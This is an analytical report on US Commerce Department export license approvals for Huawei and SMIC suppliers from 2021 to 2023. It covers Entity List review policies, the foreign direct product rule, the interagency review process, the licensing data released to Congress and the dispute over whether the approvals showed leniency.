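# Commerce Department approvals of export licenses for Huawei and SMIC suppliers, 2021–2023

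## When could companies legally sell to Huawei and SMIC?

The United States placed special export restrictions on two Chinese technology companies, Huawei and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), in 2019 and 2020. Huawei, based in Shenzhen, makes telecommunications equipment and smartphones. SMIC, based in Shanghai and partly state-owned, makes chips to other firms' designs. It is China's largest contract chipmaker, according to the engineering institution IET. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) identifies Huawei as SMIC's principal customer. In October 2021 and March 2023, at the request of Rep. Michael McCaul, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing figures that the Commerce Department had kept confidential. The department had approved licenses worth more than $100 billion for the two companies' suppliers in under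 six months, and more than $23 billion for listed Chinese companies in the first quarter of 2022.

Suppliers could legally sell to both companies throughout this period, but they needed a license for any shipment that US rules covered. Between May 2019 and December 2020, the Trump administration set the terms for granting those licenses, which the Biden administration inherited. The terms differed for each company, but both sets allowed a great deal of trade.

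### What a listing changes

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers US controls on exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Most exports don't need its permission. Of the $106.6 billion in US exports to China in 2019, $104.7 billion required no license, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Control Reforms and China* (2020).

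A sale can require a license because of the item or because of the buyer. For items, BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which describes goods, software and technology by their technical characteristics. Whether a listed item needs a license depends on where it is going, who will use it and for what. Items that fall under the US rules but are not on the list are labeled EAR99, and companies can sell most of them to most buyers without a license. Even advanced products can be free of license requirements. According to a critical review of BIS by the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Lam Research, which makes some of the world's most sophisticated chipmaking machines, told investors in 2020 that it needed no license to sell anything in China.

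The Entity List restricts sales to particular buyers. An interagency committee of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury can add a foreign company by majority vote if it finds reasonable cause to believe that the company is acting, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. The committee must vote unanimously to remove or change an entry. Once Huawei and SMIC were listed, suppliers needed a license to sell them practically any item subject to US export rules, including EAR99 goods. For example, an American firm could ship office chairs to an unlisted company in Shenzhen without a license, but needed one to ship the same chairs to Huawei.

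"The Entity List is not an embargo," the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls*, its account of licensing from 2018 to 2023. Each entry on the list has a review policy, which sets out how officials will approach license applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2020) told clients that this meant likely refusal unless the applicant made a strong case that the sale would not harm national security. Neither the statute nor the regulations define how strong the presumption is, and critics later argued that it should mean near-certain refusal. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its facts, with no stated presumption either way.

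### Huawei and the foreign direct product rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates to the Entity List effective 16 May 2019, citing a federal indictment that accused Huawei of violating US sanctions on Iran. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) required a license for all items subject to US export rules, with a presumption of denial and no exemption for older or simpler goods. A temporary general license let suppliers keep supporting existing Huawei networks and phones until BIS let it expire in August 2020.

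The listing left a large gap because many of the chips and components that Huawei bought were made outside the United States, and US rules did not cover most of those goods, even when the factories used American machines. In May 2020 BIS issued a foreign direct product rule for Huawei, which extended the license requirement to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. The rule first covered only goods that Huawei had helped design. Commenters told BIS that Huawei could still buy comparable foreign goods designed by others, and on 17 August 2020 BIS dropped the design condition.

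The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) replaced it with a two-part test. The first part is met if the item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or comes from a plant in which an essential piece of equipment is such a product. BIS read "essential" to cover equipment used at any stage of production, including testing. The second part is met if the seller knows that the item will go into, or help to make, something that Huawei produces, buys or orders, or that Huawei is a party to the deal.

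An invented example shows how far the rule reaches. A firm in Malaysia makes an 80-cent touch sensor for tablets. The sensor contains no American parts, and Huawei did not design it. The firm sells five million a year to an assembler in China, which builds them into tablets that Huawei has ordered. Before August 2020, the sale was outside US jurisdiction. But the Malaysian plant checks every finished sensor on a testing machine built with American technology of a kind that the rule specifies, so the sensor meets the first part of the test. The firm also knows the tablets are for Huawei, which meets the second. It now needs a US license to sell to the assembler, even though nothing ships from the United States and Huawei receives the sensors only inside finished tablets. BIS licenses generally run for four years, so the application would state an expected value of about $16 million.

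The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists exercise equipment, office furniture and touchscreen sensors for tablets among the Huawei-related items it approved. Mi-Yong Kim, who until June 2021 chaired the committee that settles licensing disputes, estimated in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that the rule covered tens of billions of dollars' worth of wholly foreign-made commercial goods that had previously been uncontrolled. BIS intended the rule to be broad. When a trade association asked it to exempt older technology, such as analog chips made with 28- to 130-nanometer processes, BIS refused because the government wanted to review every transaction itself.

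### The 5G line

The August 2020 notice also relaxed the license review policy for Huawei, but by less than later summaries suggest. It introduced case-by-case review for foreign-made items covered by the new rule if they could support telecom equipment "at only below the 5G level (e.g., 4G, 3G, etc.)". All other applications stayed under the presumption of denial, including those for goods shipped from the United States. When a commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to confirm that it would license non-sensitive American items that Huawei could easily get elsewhere, BIS replied that the policy for all items was a presumption of denial and that it intended to treat American and foreign-made goods comparably.

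The House Foreign Affairs Committee staff later described the policy as a presumption of denial "only for items capable of supporting 5G". The published text was stricter than that for American goods, but the description may well fit the practice. BIS has since written that Huawei and SMIC, unlike most listed companies, had "more complex licensing policies" under which agencies reviewed applications case by case. If officials gave American goods the comparable treatment that BIS had promised, the 5G distinction would have applied to them too, but neither exporters nor Congress could have learned this from the Entity List entry. In March 2023 McCaul was still asking BIS what its Huawei policy was, according to the committee's *McCaul Demands Clarification on Huawei Licensing Policy* (2023).

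The distinction between 5G and below-5G uses was unclear even for foreign-made goods. The Malaysian touch sensor would work equally well in a 4G tablet and a 5G phone, and the published note does not make clear whether such a part supports equipment "only" below 5G.

### SMIC and the words "uniquely required"

BIS added SMIC and ten related companies to the list on 18 December 2020. It cited China's policy of military-civil fusion, which directs civilian technology to military use, and evidence that SMIC dealt with companies of concern in the Chinese defense industry. SMIC denies military ties.

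SMIC's entry had two review standards from the start. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) sets a presumption of denial for "items uniquely required for production of semiconductors at advanced technology ...", which BIS defined as 10 nanometers and below, including extreme ultraviolet technology. A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. Review is "case by case for all other items".

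The word "uniquely" is hard to apply because chip factories use much of the same equipment across several generations of chips. Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, are the clearest example. Extreme ultraviolet machines serve only the most advanced nodes, so the presumption plainly covers them. The previous generation, immersion scanners, makes older chips in large volumes but can also make advanced ones if the factory exposes the same layer repeatedly. ChinaTalk's *Litho World & Commerce* explains that the first 7-nanometer chips were made this way, with three to four passes for the most critical layers. But factories making 28-nanometer chips also need immersion scanners, so the scanners are not *uniquely* required for 7-nanometer production. On a literal reading, they get case-by-case review. The issue persisted after the rule ended. In 2026 the American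 Enterprise Institute described Chinese chipmakers, led by SMIC and Huawei, as still acquiring immersion tools and repurposing them.

BIS did not publish a list of "uniquely required" items, and its officials did not clarify what the phrase covered. Orrick's *The New "Uniquely Required" Standard of U.S. Export Licensing Policy for SMIC* (2021) reports that one official took it to include items that also work at larger nodes, which would have covered the immersion scanner, but that the same official had said something conflicting on another occasion. It also reports that officials said they meant to catch only a very limited set of chokepoint technologies. According to Verdict, exporters took the narrow reading and assumed they could keep selling equipment that also worked at larger nodes.

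McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio objected within days. In a letter of 21 December 2020, they told Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross that the wording would let nearly all sales to SMIC continue "without restriction" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2020). They wanted "uniquely required" replaced with "capable of producing", and a threshold of 16 nanometers. The request was repeated in a March 2021 letter to Ross's successor, Gina Raimondo (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2021). The change would have put the immersion scanner under the presumption of denial. "Without restriction" overstated the problem, since every item under the US rules still needed a license, which officials could refuse. But SMIC did not seem very worried. It expected no major short-term effect on its operations or finances, though it did expect serious harm to its research at 10 nanometers and below (Reuters, carried by Gadgets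 360, 2020). The wording stood until BIS imposed country-wide chip controls in October 2022.

### From application to decision

To apply for its license, the Malaysian firm would describe the sensor, its use, the parties to the sale, and the expected quantity and value. Under *Part 750*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation on processing applications, BIS has nine days after registering an application to ask for missing information, decide the case itself or refer it to other agencies. A BIS licensing officer checks the item's classification, whether the stated use makes sense for the item, and whether each party may receive it, according to *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (Scott, 2024), an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general. If the application has a crucial defect that BIS cannot correct, BIS returns it without action, which is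 neither an approval nor a denial.

Defense, State and Energy then have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An agency that recommends denial must give reasons and cite a legal basis. If an agency doesn't respond, BIS treats it as having no objection. The review ends if the agencies agree.

If Defense objects to the sensor and the other agencies do not, the case goes to the Operating Committee, made up of civil servants from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy. Its chair is a career BIS employee who is supposed to be neutral. In most cases the members make recommendations and the chair decides, so the chair can approve a license even if several agencies object. The committee votes on the exceptions, which include commercial communications satellites and certain jet engine technology.

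Defense would have five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which consists of more senior political officials and decides by majority vote. A tie leaves the Operating Committee chair's decision in place. The next level is the Export Administration Review Board, a cabinet-level body chaired by the Commerce Secretary, which also decides by majority vote. A dissenting agency can appeal the board's decision to the President. The whole process has a 90-day limit, which excludes time spent on steps such as background checks on the buyer or negotiations over conditions.

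Kim said that only about 1% of applications reach the Operating Committee, and that 5% to 10% of its decisions go on to the advisory committee. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, agencies escalated 380 applications in fiscal year 2019. The Operating Committee's chair decided 179 of them without consensus and approved 123 of those. In 23 of the 179, or about one in eight, the chair overruled the majority of agencies.

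Those figures come from before most of the Huawei cases and all of the SMIC ones. Kim wrote in the Bass, Berry & Sims article that the committees later faced a "massive number" of disputes over listed companies because the new rules did not make clear what officials should approve or deny. Only some decisions set precedents. In October 2021, the month of the first disclosure, Kim still found it very difficult to guess the outcome of many applications involving Huawei or SMIC.

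## What did the released license records show?

Exporters had to guess how officials would decide partly because license records are secret. Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that authorizes these controls, requires the government to withhold applications, licenses, decisions and anything submitted in connection with them, even when someone requests them under the Freedom of Information Act. The government can release them only if the Commerce Secretary finds that doing so is in the national interest.

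Congress has a separate way to get the information. Under the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, Commerce must give it to a committee with jurisdiction if the chair or ranking minority member asks for it. The committee and its members may not disclose confidential submissions unless "the full committee determines" that withholding them is "contrary to the national interest". When McCaul began asking, he was the senior Republican on a committee with a Democratic majority, so he could demand the data himself but needed the full committee's determination to publish it.

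### From request to release

McCaul first asked for a quarterly report on license applications in a letter to Ross on 9 November 2020. It was to list each application's applicant, item, end user, value and outcome, along with aggregate statistics. BIS replied that this was too difficult and time-consuming to compile, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Again Requests BIS Provide Information Asked for in November*. Much of the same information then appeared in a Reuters article, and McCaul complained that BIS had let the press have information it refused to give Congress.

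On 18 May 2021, more than six months after the letter, BIS gave the committee data on Huawei and SMIC. McCaul had asked about every Chinese company on the Entity List.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee authorized publication on 21 October 2021 by unanimous consent, without a roll call. The transcript, *Markup of Various Measures* (2022), records that McCaul asked for consent on national-interest grounds and that the Democratic chairman, Gregory Meeks, answered "So ordered." *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* (Freifeld and Alper, 2021), published by Reuters, reported that the committee voted. The consent covered only aggregate data. Applicants' names, brand names, item descriptions, classification numbers and license numbers stayed secret, so outsiders could not check what any particular license was for.

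The committee received no more licensing data through the end of 2022. In March 2021, McCaul and Rubio had asked for all SMIC decisions and received no answer. In March 2022, they asked for monthly SMIC figures, and nine months later they received a two-page letter that contained none. On 13 January 2023, McCaul, by then chairman, reissued the requests in a letter to Raimondo, set a two-week deadline and threatened "compulsory process", meaning subpoenas (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023).

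BIS delivered a second batch within weeks. McCaul announced its headline figure at a hearing on 28 February, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023) credits Meeks with supporting the release. The committee published the full breakdown on 3 March in *McCaul Shares Updated Data on Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies* (2023). Three days later, McCaul wrote to BIS again to ask how many Huawei licenses would remain in effect if BIS stopped issuing new ones, how long they ran and what they were worth (House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023)).

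In August 2025 Congress wrote much of the 2020 request into law. The amended *Licensing* section of the U.S. Code requires a report to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees on applications involving listed companies in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The list of details required for each application matches the one in McCaul's first letter nearly word for word.

### Huawei and SMIC, November 2020 to April 2021

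The 2021 release covers decisions from 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021. The law firm Foley Hoag published the exact dollar values in *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*, and Freifeld and Alper reported how many approvals were for goods that needed a license only because of the buyer.

| Outcome | Huawei suppliers | SMIC suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 113 ($61.4 billion) | 188 ($41.9 billion) |
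| Approved, license needed only because of the buyer | 80 | 121 |
| Returned without action | 48 ($29.8 billion) | 17 ($1.2 billion) |
| Denied | 2 ($57 million) | 1 ($57 million) |
| Sum of outcomes | 163 ($91.3 billion) | 206 ($43.1 billion) |

The approvals total 301 licenses worth about $103 billion. The dollar figure is the sum of exporters' estimates for the whole life of each license, and Commerce told Reuters that companies use only around half of all licenses.

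About two-thirds of the approvals, 201 of 301, were for goods that needed a license only because of the buyer. In Foley Hoag's breakdown, these correspond to EAR99 goods and items on the Commerce Control List solely for antiterrorism reasons, which companies can usually ship to China without a license. BIS noted that nearly half of the items in these two groups were semiconductors, and that in many cases the end user was neither Huawei nor SMIC. The other 100 licenses, 33 for Huawei and 67 for SMIC, covered more tightly controlled items, mainly in electronics and telecommunications and, for SMIC, materials processing.

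The two-thirds share does not necessarily apply to the $103 billion. The average Huawei approval was worth about $544 million and the average SMIC approval about $223 million, so a few very large licenses could make up most of the value of either group of goods.

BIS denied three of the 369 applications, or less than 1%, a figure McCaul's office later stressed in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Urges BIS to Provide Legally Required Documents Before Hill Testimony*. But BIS returned another 65, or about 18%, and for Huawei the returned applications made up almost a third of the total value.

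How to count those returns isn't obvious. The chart in the 2023 release, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List*, gives five possible reasons for one:

- the applicant asked for the application back
- an exception to the license requirement applies
- the goods are outside Commerce's jurisdiction
- required documents are missing
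- officials cannot reach the applicant

An exporter whose application is returned can go ahead without a license if an exception applies or the goods are outside Commerce's jurisdiction. Otherwise, the sale stops at least until the exporter reapplies. Foley Hoag suspects that some applicants asked for their applications back because BIS opposed them, which would make those returns effectively refusals. Counting every return as a refusal therefore overstates how much trade BIS stopped, and ignoring returns understates it.

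Foley Hoag gives a total of 169 Huawei applications, but the outcomes add up to only 163, and it does not explain the other six. It also calculates the 69.3% approval rate from the smaller total (113 out of 163) and the 28.4% return rate from the larger one (48 out of 169). Using 169 for both would lower the approval rate to 66.9%. The difference is small, and a simple error is quite possible. The Bureau of Industry and Security later described its past method of collecting licensing data as heavily manual, built on a system designed mainly in 2006, and prone to inconsistencies.

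The two Huawei denials totaled $57,408,002, and the single SMIC denial was worth $57,408,000. The most likely explanation is that one application named both companies and BIS counted it in both tables, while the other Huawei denial had a token value of two dollars. If BIS treated approvals the same way, the $103 billion total counts some licenses twice, but the aggregate data don't show how many.

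The period also spans two administrations, and the totals combine them. Donald Trump was president for roughly the first ten weeks and Joe Biden for the last thirteen. BIS may have granted a large share of the approvals before the change of administration, though Rubio told Reuters that they were another example of Biden not taking the Chinese threat seriously. The share is probably smaller for SMIC, which had been on the Entity List for only about a month when Biden took office.

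### All listed Chinese companies, January to March 2022

The 2023 release covers applications involving any Chinese company on the Entity List, not just Huawei and SMIC, that were decided from 3 January to 31 March 2022. Freifeld (2023) reported in *US approved 192 licenses for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022* that BIS decided 242 applications in that period. BIS approved 192, worth more than $23 billion, denied 19 and returned 31.

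The release does not separate out Huawei and SMIC, but approvals for their suppliers in that quarter cannot have exceeded the total of about $23 billion. In the period covered by the 2021 release, BIS had approved licenses for those suppliers at a rate of about $57 billion a quarter. The quarterly value of their approvals had therefore fallen by more than half.

Of the 192 approvals, 115 (60%) included controlled technology, compared with about a third in the 2021 release. The increase may reflect a shift toward more sensitive goods, but the two shares may not measure the same thing, which makes them hard to compare. The 2021 figures group antiterrorism-only items with EAR99 goods, even though antiterrorism-only items are on the Commerce Control List. If the 2023 chart counts those items as controlled, some or all of the increase comes from the change in classification.

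A license that "included" controlled technology may also have covered other goods. According to a note on the committee's chart, 9 of the 15 controlled licenses that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) denied also included EAR99 technologies. A license for a large quantity of ordinary parts and one controlled component would presumably count among the 115, so that number doesn't show how much of the $23 billion was for controlled technology. In *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), BIS described the approvals as primarily for "low-technology" EAR99 goods and other items that posed no significant national security concern. That description and the count of 115 could both be accurate.

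### The six-year totals

In July 2024, after another request from the committee, BIS published its own summary for 2018 to 2023, again covering all Chinese companies on the Entity List. Over those six years, officials reviewed 3,934 applications. They approved 2,641, worth about $335 billion, and denied, revoked or returned 1,293, worth about $545 billion.

About two-thirds of the value approved over the six years was approved in 2021. BIS received only five such applications in 2018. The number peaked at 1,751 in 2021, the first full year in which both the Huawei foreign direct product rule and the SMIC listing were in force. Officials decided applications worth nearly $560 billion that year, approving $222 billion and denying, revoking or returning more than $337 billion.

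The approval rate by number of applications differs greatly from the rate by dollar value. A dash means the rate cannot be calculated from the reported figures.

| Applications | Approved, by count | Approved, by value |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Nov 2020–Apr 2021 | 69% | 67% |
| SMIC, Nov 2020–Apr 2021 | 91% | 97% |
| All listed Chinese companies, 2021 | – | 40% |
| All listed Chinese companies, Jan–Mar 2022 | 79% | – |
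| All listed Chinese companies, 2018–2023 | 67% | 38% |

Over the six years, BIS approved two in three applications but less than two-fifths of their total dollar value. The applications it did not approve averaged about $421 million, against $127 million for approvals. Officials may have been tougher on the biggest deals, but the totals can also count the same proposed sale twice. If an exporter corrects a returned application and BIS approves it on refiling, the sale appears in both the $545 billion not approved and the $335 billion approved. A few refiled applications of Huawei's usual size would add billions to the unapproved total without BIS having blocked those sales.

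Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* quoted BIS's objection that the original data were "an arbitrary snapshot in time". The 2021 figures suggest that the snapshot's approval rate was indeed unrepresentative. BIS approved 77% of the value it decided for Huawei and SMIC combined in those months, compared with 40% for all listed Chinese companies over the whole of 2021. The snapshot contains about $31 billion in denied and returned applications, so it leaves out at least $305 billion of the unapproved value for 2021. It also leaves out almost $120 billion of that year's approved value. A fuller release would have shown a lower approval rate and a much larger total value of approvals.

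### Why the totals cannot be added

The dollar figures overlap, so adding them counts some licenses more than once. The $335 billion for 2018–2023 includes both the $222 billion for 2021 and the $23 billion for early 2022. The $103 billion for Huawei and SMIC falls within the same six years, some of it in 2021.

Freifeld and Alper also cited earlier Reuters reporting that $87 billion in Huawei licenses were approved under Trump after the company's listing in May 2019. That figure and the $61 billion in the 2021 release both cover the last ten weeks of Trump's presidency, so adding them could count some licenses twice. The total value of Huawei approvals up to 20 April 2021 is therefore between $87 billion, if BIS granted all of the $61 billion in those ten weeks, and $148 billion, if it granted none of it then.

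Subtracting the figures from one another is also risky. Removing 2021 and early 2022 from the six-year total leaves about $90 billion for 2018 through 2020 and the 21 months after March 2022. The $87 billion reported for Huawei under Trump would account for nearly all of that. BIS may have approved much of the $87 billion in January 2021, or approved very little after March 2022. The totals may also count different things. The 2024 summary groups revoked licenses with denials, so a license that Reuters counted as an approval in 2021 may be counted with the denials in 2024.

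## Do the approvals show that BIS was too lenient?

McCaul took the figures as evidence that BIS almost never refused an application. On 28 February 2023, at the hearing where he announced the second batch of data, he questioned Alan Estevez, the under secretary who led BIS. According to the transcript, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP Aggression* (2023), he warned BIS not to "mindlessly green light sensitive technology sales". He cited a Chinese spy balloon, reportedly carrying Western-made parts, and a hypersonic missile test, but in that statement he did not trace either to a license for a listed company. He then asked Estevez how denying only 8% of applications was consistent with a promise to do everything in BIS's power to keep sensitive technology from China's military.

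Estevez answered that the Entity List was "not a blanket embargo", that Defense, State and Energy took part in every decision, and that separate rules applied to Huawei and SMIC. Rubio had made a similar complaint in 2021, telling Freifeld and Alper that Biden needed to explain why the two companies kept receiving "waivers". Exports to the companies were not banned, so "waivers" is a misleading word for the licenses.

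The fullest case against BIS is a 90-day review that McCaul's staff published in December 2023. It drew on Steve Coonen, who spent nearly 14 years as an analyst in the Defense Department's technology security office, and Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), McCaul concluded that BIS had allowed "a virtually unrestricted flow of American technology" to companies under Communist Party control. This is too strong, because in 2021 BIS turned down or sent back applications worth far more than those it approved. Some of the review's narrower criticisms hold up better than this conclusion.

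### Were denials really rare?

BIS rarely denied SMIC license applications outright. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024), McCaul was still pointing out that BIS had denied fewer than 1% of the SMIC applications in the 2021 release. That is correct (one of 206), but the figure does not count any of the 17 returned applications as stopped by BIS.

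CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, made this objection to critics of BIS more generally. It calculated approval rates for all exports to China, leaving out the release of technology to Chinese nationals in the United States. The other rows show the same calculation for the committee's figures.

| Applications | Approved, with returns counted | Approved, with returns left out |
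|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Nov 2020–Apr 2021 | 69% | 98% |
| SMIC, Nov 2020–Apr 2021 | 91% | 99% |
| All listed Chinese companies, Jan–Mar 2022 | 79% | 91% |
| All exports to China, fiscal 2018–2022 (CSET) | 73% | 92–93% |

Whether to count returned applications matters most for Huawei, where it changes the approval rate by 29 percentage points. CSET prefers to count them. That seems right as a description of how BIS handled its caseload, though not every return stopped a sale. BIS itself complained in 2023 that the aggregate data left out the share of returned applications that were never refiled, but it did not supply that figure.

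Even with returns counted, BIS approved most applications. Its main explanation is that companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge of licensing, told a congressional committee five days after the review appeared that exporters tend to seek licenses for sales that qualify for case-by-case review rather than those under a presumption of denial (Kendler 2023, *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). As evidence, she noted that applications for China fell by 26.2% between 2021 and 2022. Meeks had made the same point at the February hearing and called it "disingenuous" to infer problem sales from the totals.

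A high approval rate can't show whether BIS was lenient or strict, because suppliers may not apply for licenses they expect BIS to refuse. Suppose suppliers have 100 possible sales to a listed company. A strict agency would allow 36 of them, and suppliers, who can foresee most of the refusals, apply for only 40. A lenient agency would allow 90, and suppliers apply for all 100. Both agencies approve 90% of applications. To tell them apart, someone would need to know which sales companies never proposed, and BIS has no record of those.

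Exporters also may not have foreseen refusals as well as BIS suggests. BIS wrote in 2023 that they had "clear guidance" on likely outcomes. Yet Kim, who had chaired the committee that settles disputes, found many Huawei and SMIC cases very hard to predict, and in 2021 exporters filed applications worth $337 billion that BIS did not approve. Some of that total probably counts the same sales twice, but it still seems too large for companies that applied only when they expected approval. The fall in applications in 2022 could also have other causes, such as weaker demand or licenses from 2021 that were still valid.

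CSET also compares BIS with the State Department office that licenses arms exports, which denied only 0.7% of applications in fiscal 2021 and approved 81%. This shows that very low denial rates are normal in export licensing. The comparison is a weak defense of approvals for Huawei, though, because arms exporters mostly sell to friendly governments and US law bars nearly all arms sales to China.

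Other Chinese buyers are a closer comparison. According to Reuters' *US approved 70 per cent of export licence applications from China* (2023), Estevez put the approval rate for all of China at 69.9% in fiscal 2022, with returns counted. The rate for listed companies was 79% in one quarter of that year. A higher rate for companies that the government had singled out as threats could suggest leniency, but it could also reflect the goods involved. Listed companies need licenses even for ordinary goods that anyone else in China can buy freely, and those applications should be easier to approve. The gap is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of goods.

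### Did Commerce override the security agencies?

Nikakhtar told the committee that BIS saw itself "more as an export promotion agency" than as a national security regulator. The review's main statistical evidence for this is three years of figures that House Foreign Affairs Committee staff obtained on the Operating Committee, whose BIS chair can overrule the other agencies.

| | Fiscal 2017 | Fiscal 2018 | Fiscal 2019 |
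|---|---|---|---|
| Applications escalated | 336 | 326 | 380 |
| Chair's decisions without consensus | 112 | 121 | 179 |
| Of those, approved | 66 | 66 | 123 |
| Of those, denied | 46 | 48 | 47 |
| Decisions against the majority of agencies | 18 | 19 | 23 |
| Appeals to the next level | 17 | 26 | 18 |

The staff stressed that decisions made without consensus rose 60% in two years, and that the chair seemed to side with a single agency in more than a tenth of them. They worried that Commerce, which supplies both the chair and a voting member, was abusing that position.

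The figures give only limited support to the claim that BIS was too lenient. The share of contested decisions that went against the majority fell from 16% to 13%, and the chair denied 141 of the 412 contested applications, or about a third. The figures don't show whether the chair overruled the majority to approve or to deny, so some of those 60 decisions may have been denials that most agencies opposed. The figures also cover exports to all countries, not just China.

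The record partly supports Estevez's point about joint decisions. BIS processed more than 41,000 applications in fiscal 2021, and agencies took less than 1% of them to the Operating Committee. In the rest, the other departments agreed, gave way or did not respond in time. But like the companies that don't apply, officials may not object if they expect the chair to overrule them. The staff also complained that the deadline for appeals is too short for the paperwork required. In 2019 the chair went against the majority 23 times and agencies appealed only 18 decisions of any kind, so at least five of the 23 were not appealed.

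The review recommended that the Operating Committee decide every license by majority vote. Coonen also wanted a denial by majority vote to be final and a two-to-two tie to count as a denial. Besides removing the chair's power, his version would favor denial, because any two of the four departments could block a sale.

The staff also suspected that BIS was breaking its own rules on consulting other departments. The Commerce Department's inspector general independently reviewed a sample of 76 of the 17,801 licenses that BIS approved for China between October 2017 and September 2022. Scott reported in September 2024 that, for each license, auditors checked the parties, the item's classification, the stated use and whether BIS had referred the application to the right departments. They found no approval that broke the regulations.

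The audit found no violations in the 76 licenses it sampled. This is good evidence against widespread rule-breaking, but it is less conclusive than the audit's stated margin of error of zero suggests. If the 76 licenses were a simple random sample, the result would still be compatible, at the audit's 90% confidence level, with a violation rate of up to about 3%, or some 530 licenses. That estimate is only a rough guide because the sampling was more complicated. The sample also covered China as a whole, and the audit gives no separate result for listed companies.

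The auditors tested whether officials followed the policy, while critics mostly argue that the policy was wrong. Checking that a stated use is normal for an item does not establish what the buyer did with it. The audit's conclusion that the process adequately reduced the risk of helping China's military is therefore based on compliance with procedure. The audit also does not refute the staff's separate complaint that BIS makes the final decision on how to classify an item, because the auditors compared items with the existing list and did not ask whether the list was strict enough.

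The audit did fault BIS's oversight of one exemption. When BIS tightened chip controls in October 2022, it let US companies share the newly controlled technology, without a license, with Chinese nationals working in the United States. Auditors found that BIS relied on the companies' internal safeguards but had no program to assess them. They did not dispute the exemption itself, but recommended steps to reduce the risk, and BIS agreed.

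### What should "presumption of denial" mean?

The critics have a stronger case about the review standard. A presumption of denial has no legal definition, so Congress can't easily show that an approval violated one. The review describes a proposed sale of controlled technology to a company on the Entity List for its part in abuses in Xinjiang. Commerce and Defense argued that the sale should go ahead because the technology was unrelated to the reason for the listing. State was worried about the sale, but the license was approved despite the presumption of denial.

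That decision shows how much the standard left to officials' judgment. The Defense Department sided with Commerce, which fits poorly with the view that Commerce was overriding the security agencies.

The staff recommended defining the presumption to mean that officials will refuse a license "essentially in every instance", and applying it to all items for all listed companies. They also wanted each listing to cover the company and all its affiliates, because BIS often listed some affiliates and left others free to buy. For China generally, they recommended a policy of denial for every item controlled for national security reasons on the Commerce Control List. Coonen and Nikakhtar both supported some form of this change.

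Defining "presumption of denial" would make BIS easier to hold to account, and the definition would not have to be as strict as the committee's, which would turn most listings into near-embargoes. That may be the right policy, but it was not the policy in 2021, when SMIC's suppliers were entitled to case-by-case review for most goods. No presumption of denial applied to those goods, so BIS did not violate one by approving their sale.

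### Is inherited policy a defense?

BIS and the Commerce Department repeatedly said the Biden administration was applying policies set under Trump. A former senior Commerce official from the Trump administration supported them in 2021, telling Freifeld and Alper anonymously that the policy had kept leading-edge technology from the two companies without needless harm to other US exports, and that the release seemed "designed to mislead people and generate headlines". His support matters because he was siding with an administration of the other party, but he was also defending his own administration's record.

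The history is a good answer to Rubio, who blamed the approvals on Biden, but a weaker answer to the charge that BIS was too lenient. The inherited policies did not require officials to approve any license. Case-by-case review allows refusals, and the published policy for American goods going to Huawei was a presumption of denial. The administration could also have sought to change the policies. Biden had been in office for 25 months when Estevez told McCaul in February 2023 that the rule allowing Huawei to buy items "below 5G" still stood and was "under assessment". According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McCaul wrote in a letter a week later that this answer was concerning because BIS seemed to be denying few if any Huawei licenses, even for controlled items.

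BIS could not change a company's Entity List entry alone, because changes need a unanimous vote, so a single department could have blocked a stricter Huawei policy. But Estevez did not tell McCaul that any department had done so, and in October 2022 BIS tightened the terms for SMIC another way, through its country-wide chip controls. The voting rule is a reasonable defense of approvals in early 2021, when the new administration had just taken office, but it becomes a weaker one with each later quarter.

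### How sensitive were the goods?

BIS said the early 2022 licenses were primarily for low-technology and other harmless items. Of the 192 approvals, 115 included controlled technology, but it is hard to test the claim against that count, partly because the "other items" can include controlled ones that officials judged harmless for the buyer's stated use. The claim therefore partly restates the judgment that the critics dispute.

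The review criticizes BIS for treating "EAR99" as a synonym for "harmless". It notes that Russian weapons used in Ukraine contained many EAR99 components, and that until October 2022 BIS had no controls on sales to China of graphics processors, the chips widely used for AI. These examples show that EAR99 items are not always low technology. But they mostly concern buyers who needed no license, whereas officials had the chance to stop sensitive sales to listed companies. The examples therefore support adding items to the Commerce Control List, which the review also recommended, more than they support the claim that BIS misjudged particular licenses.

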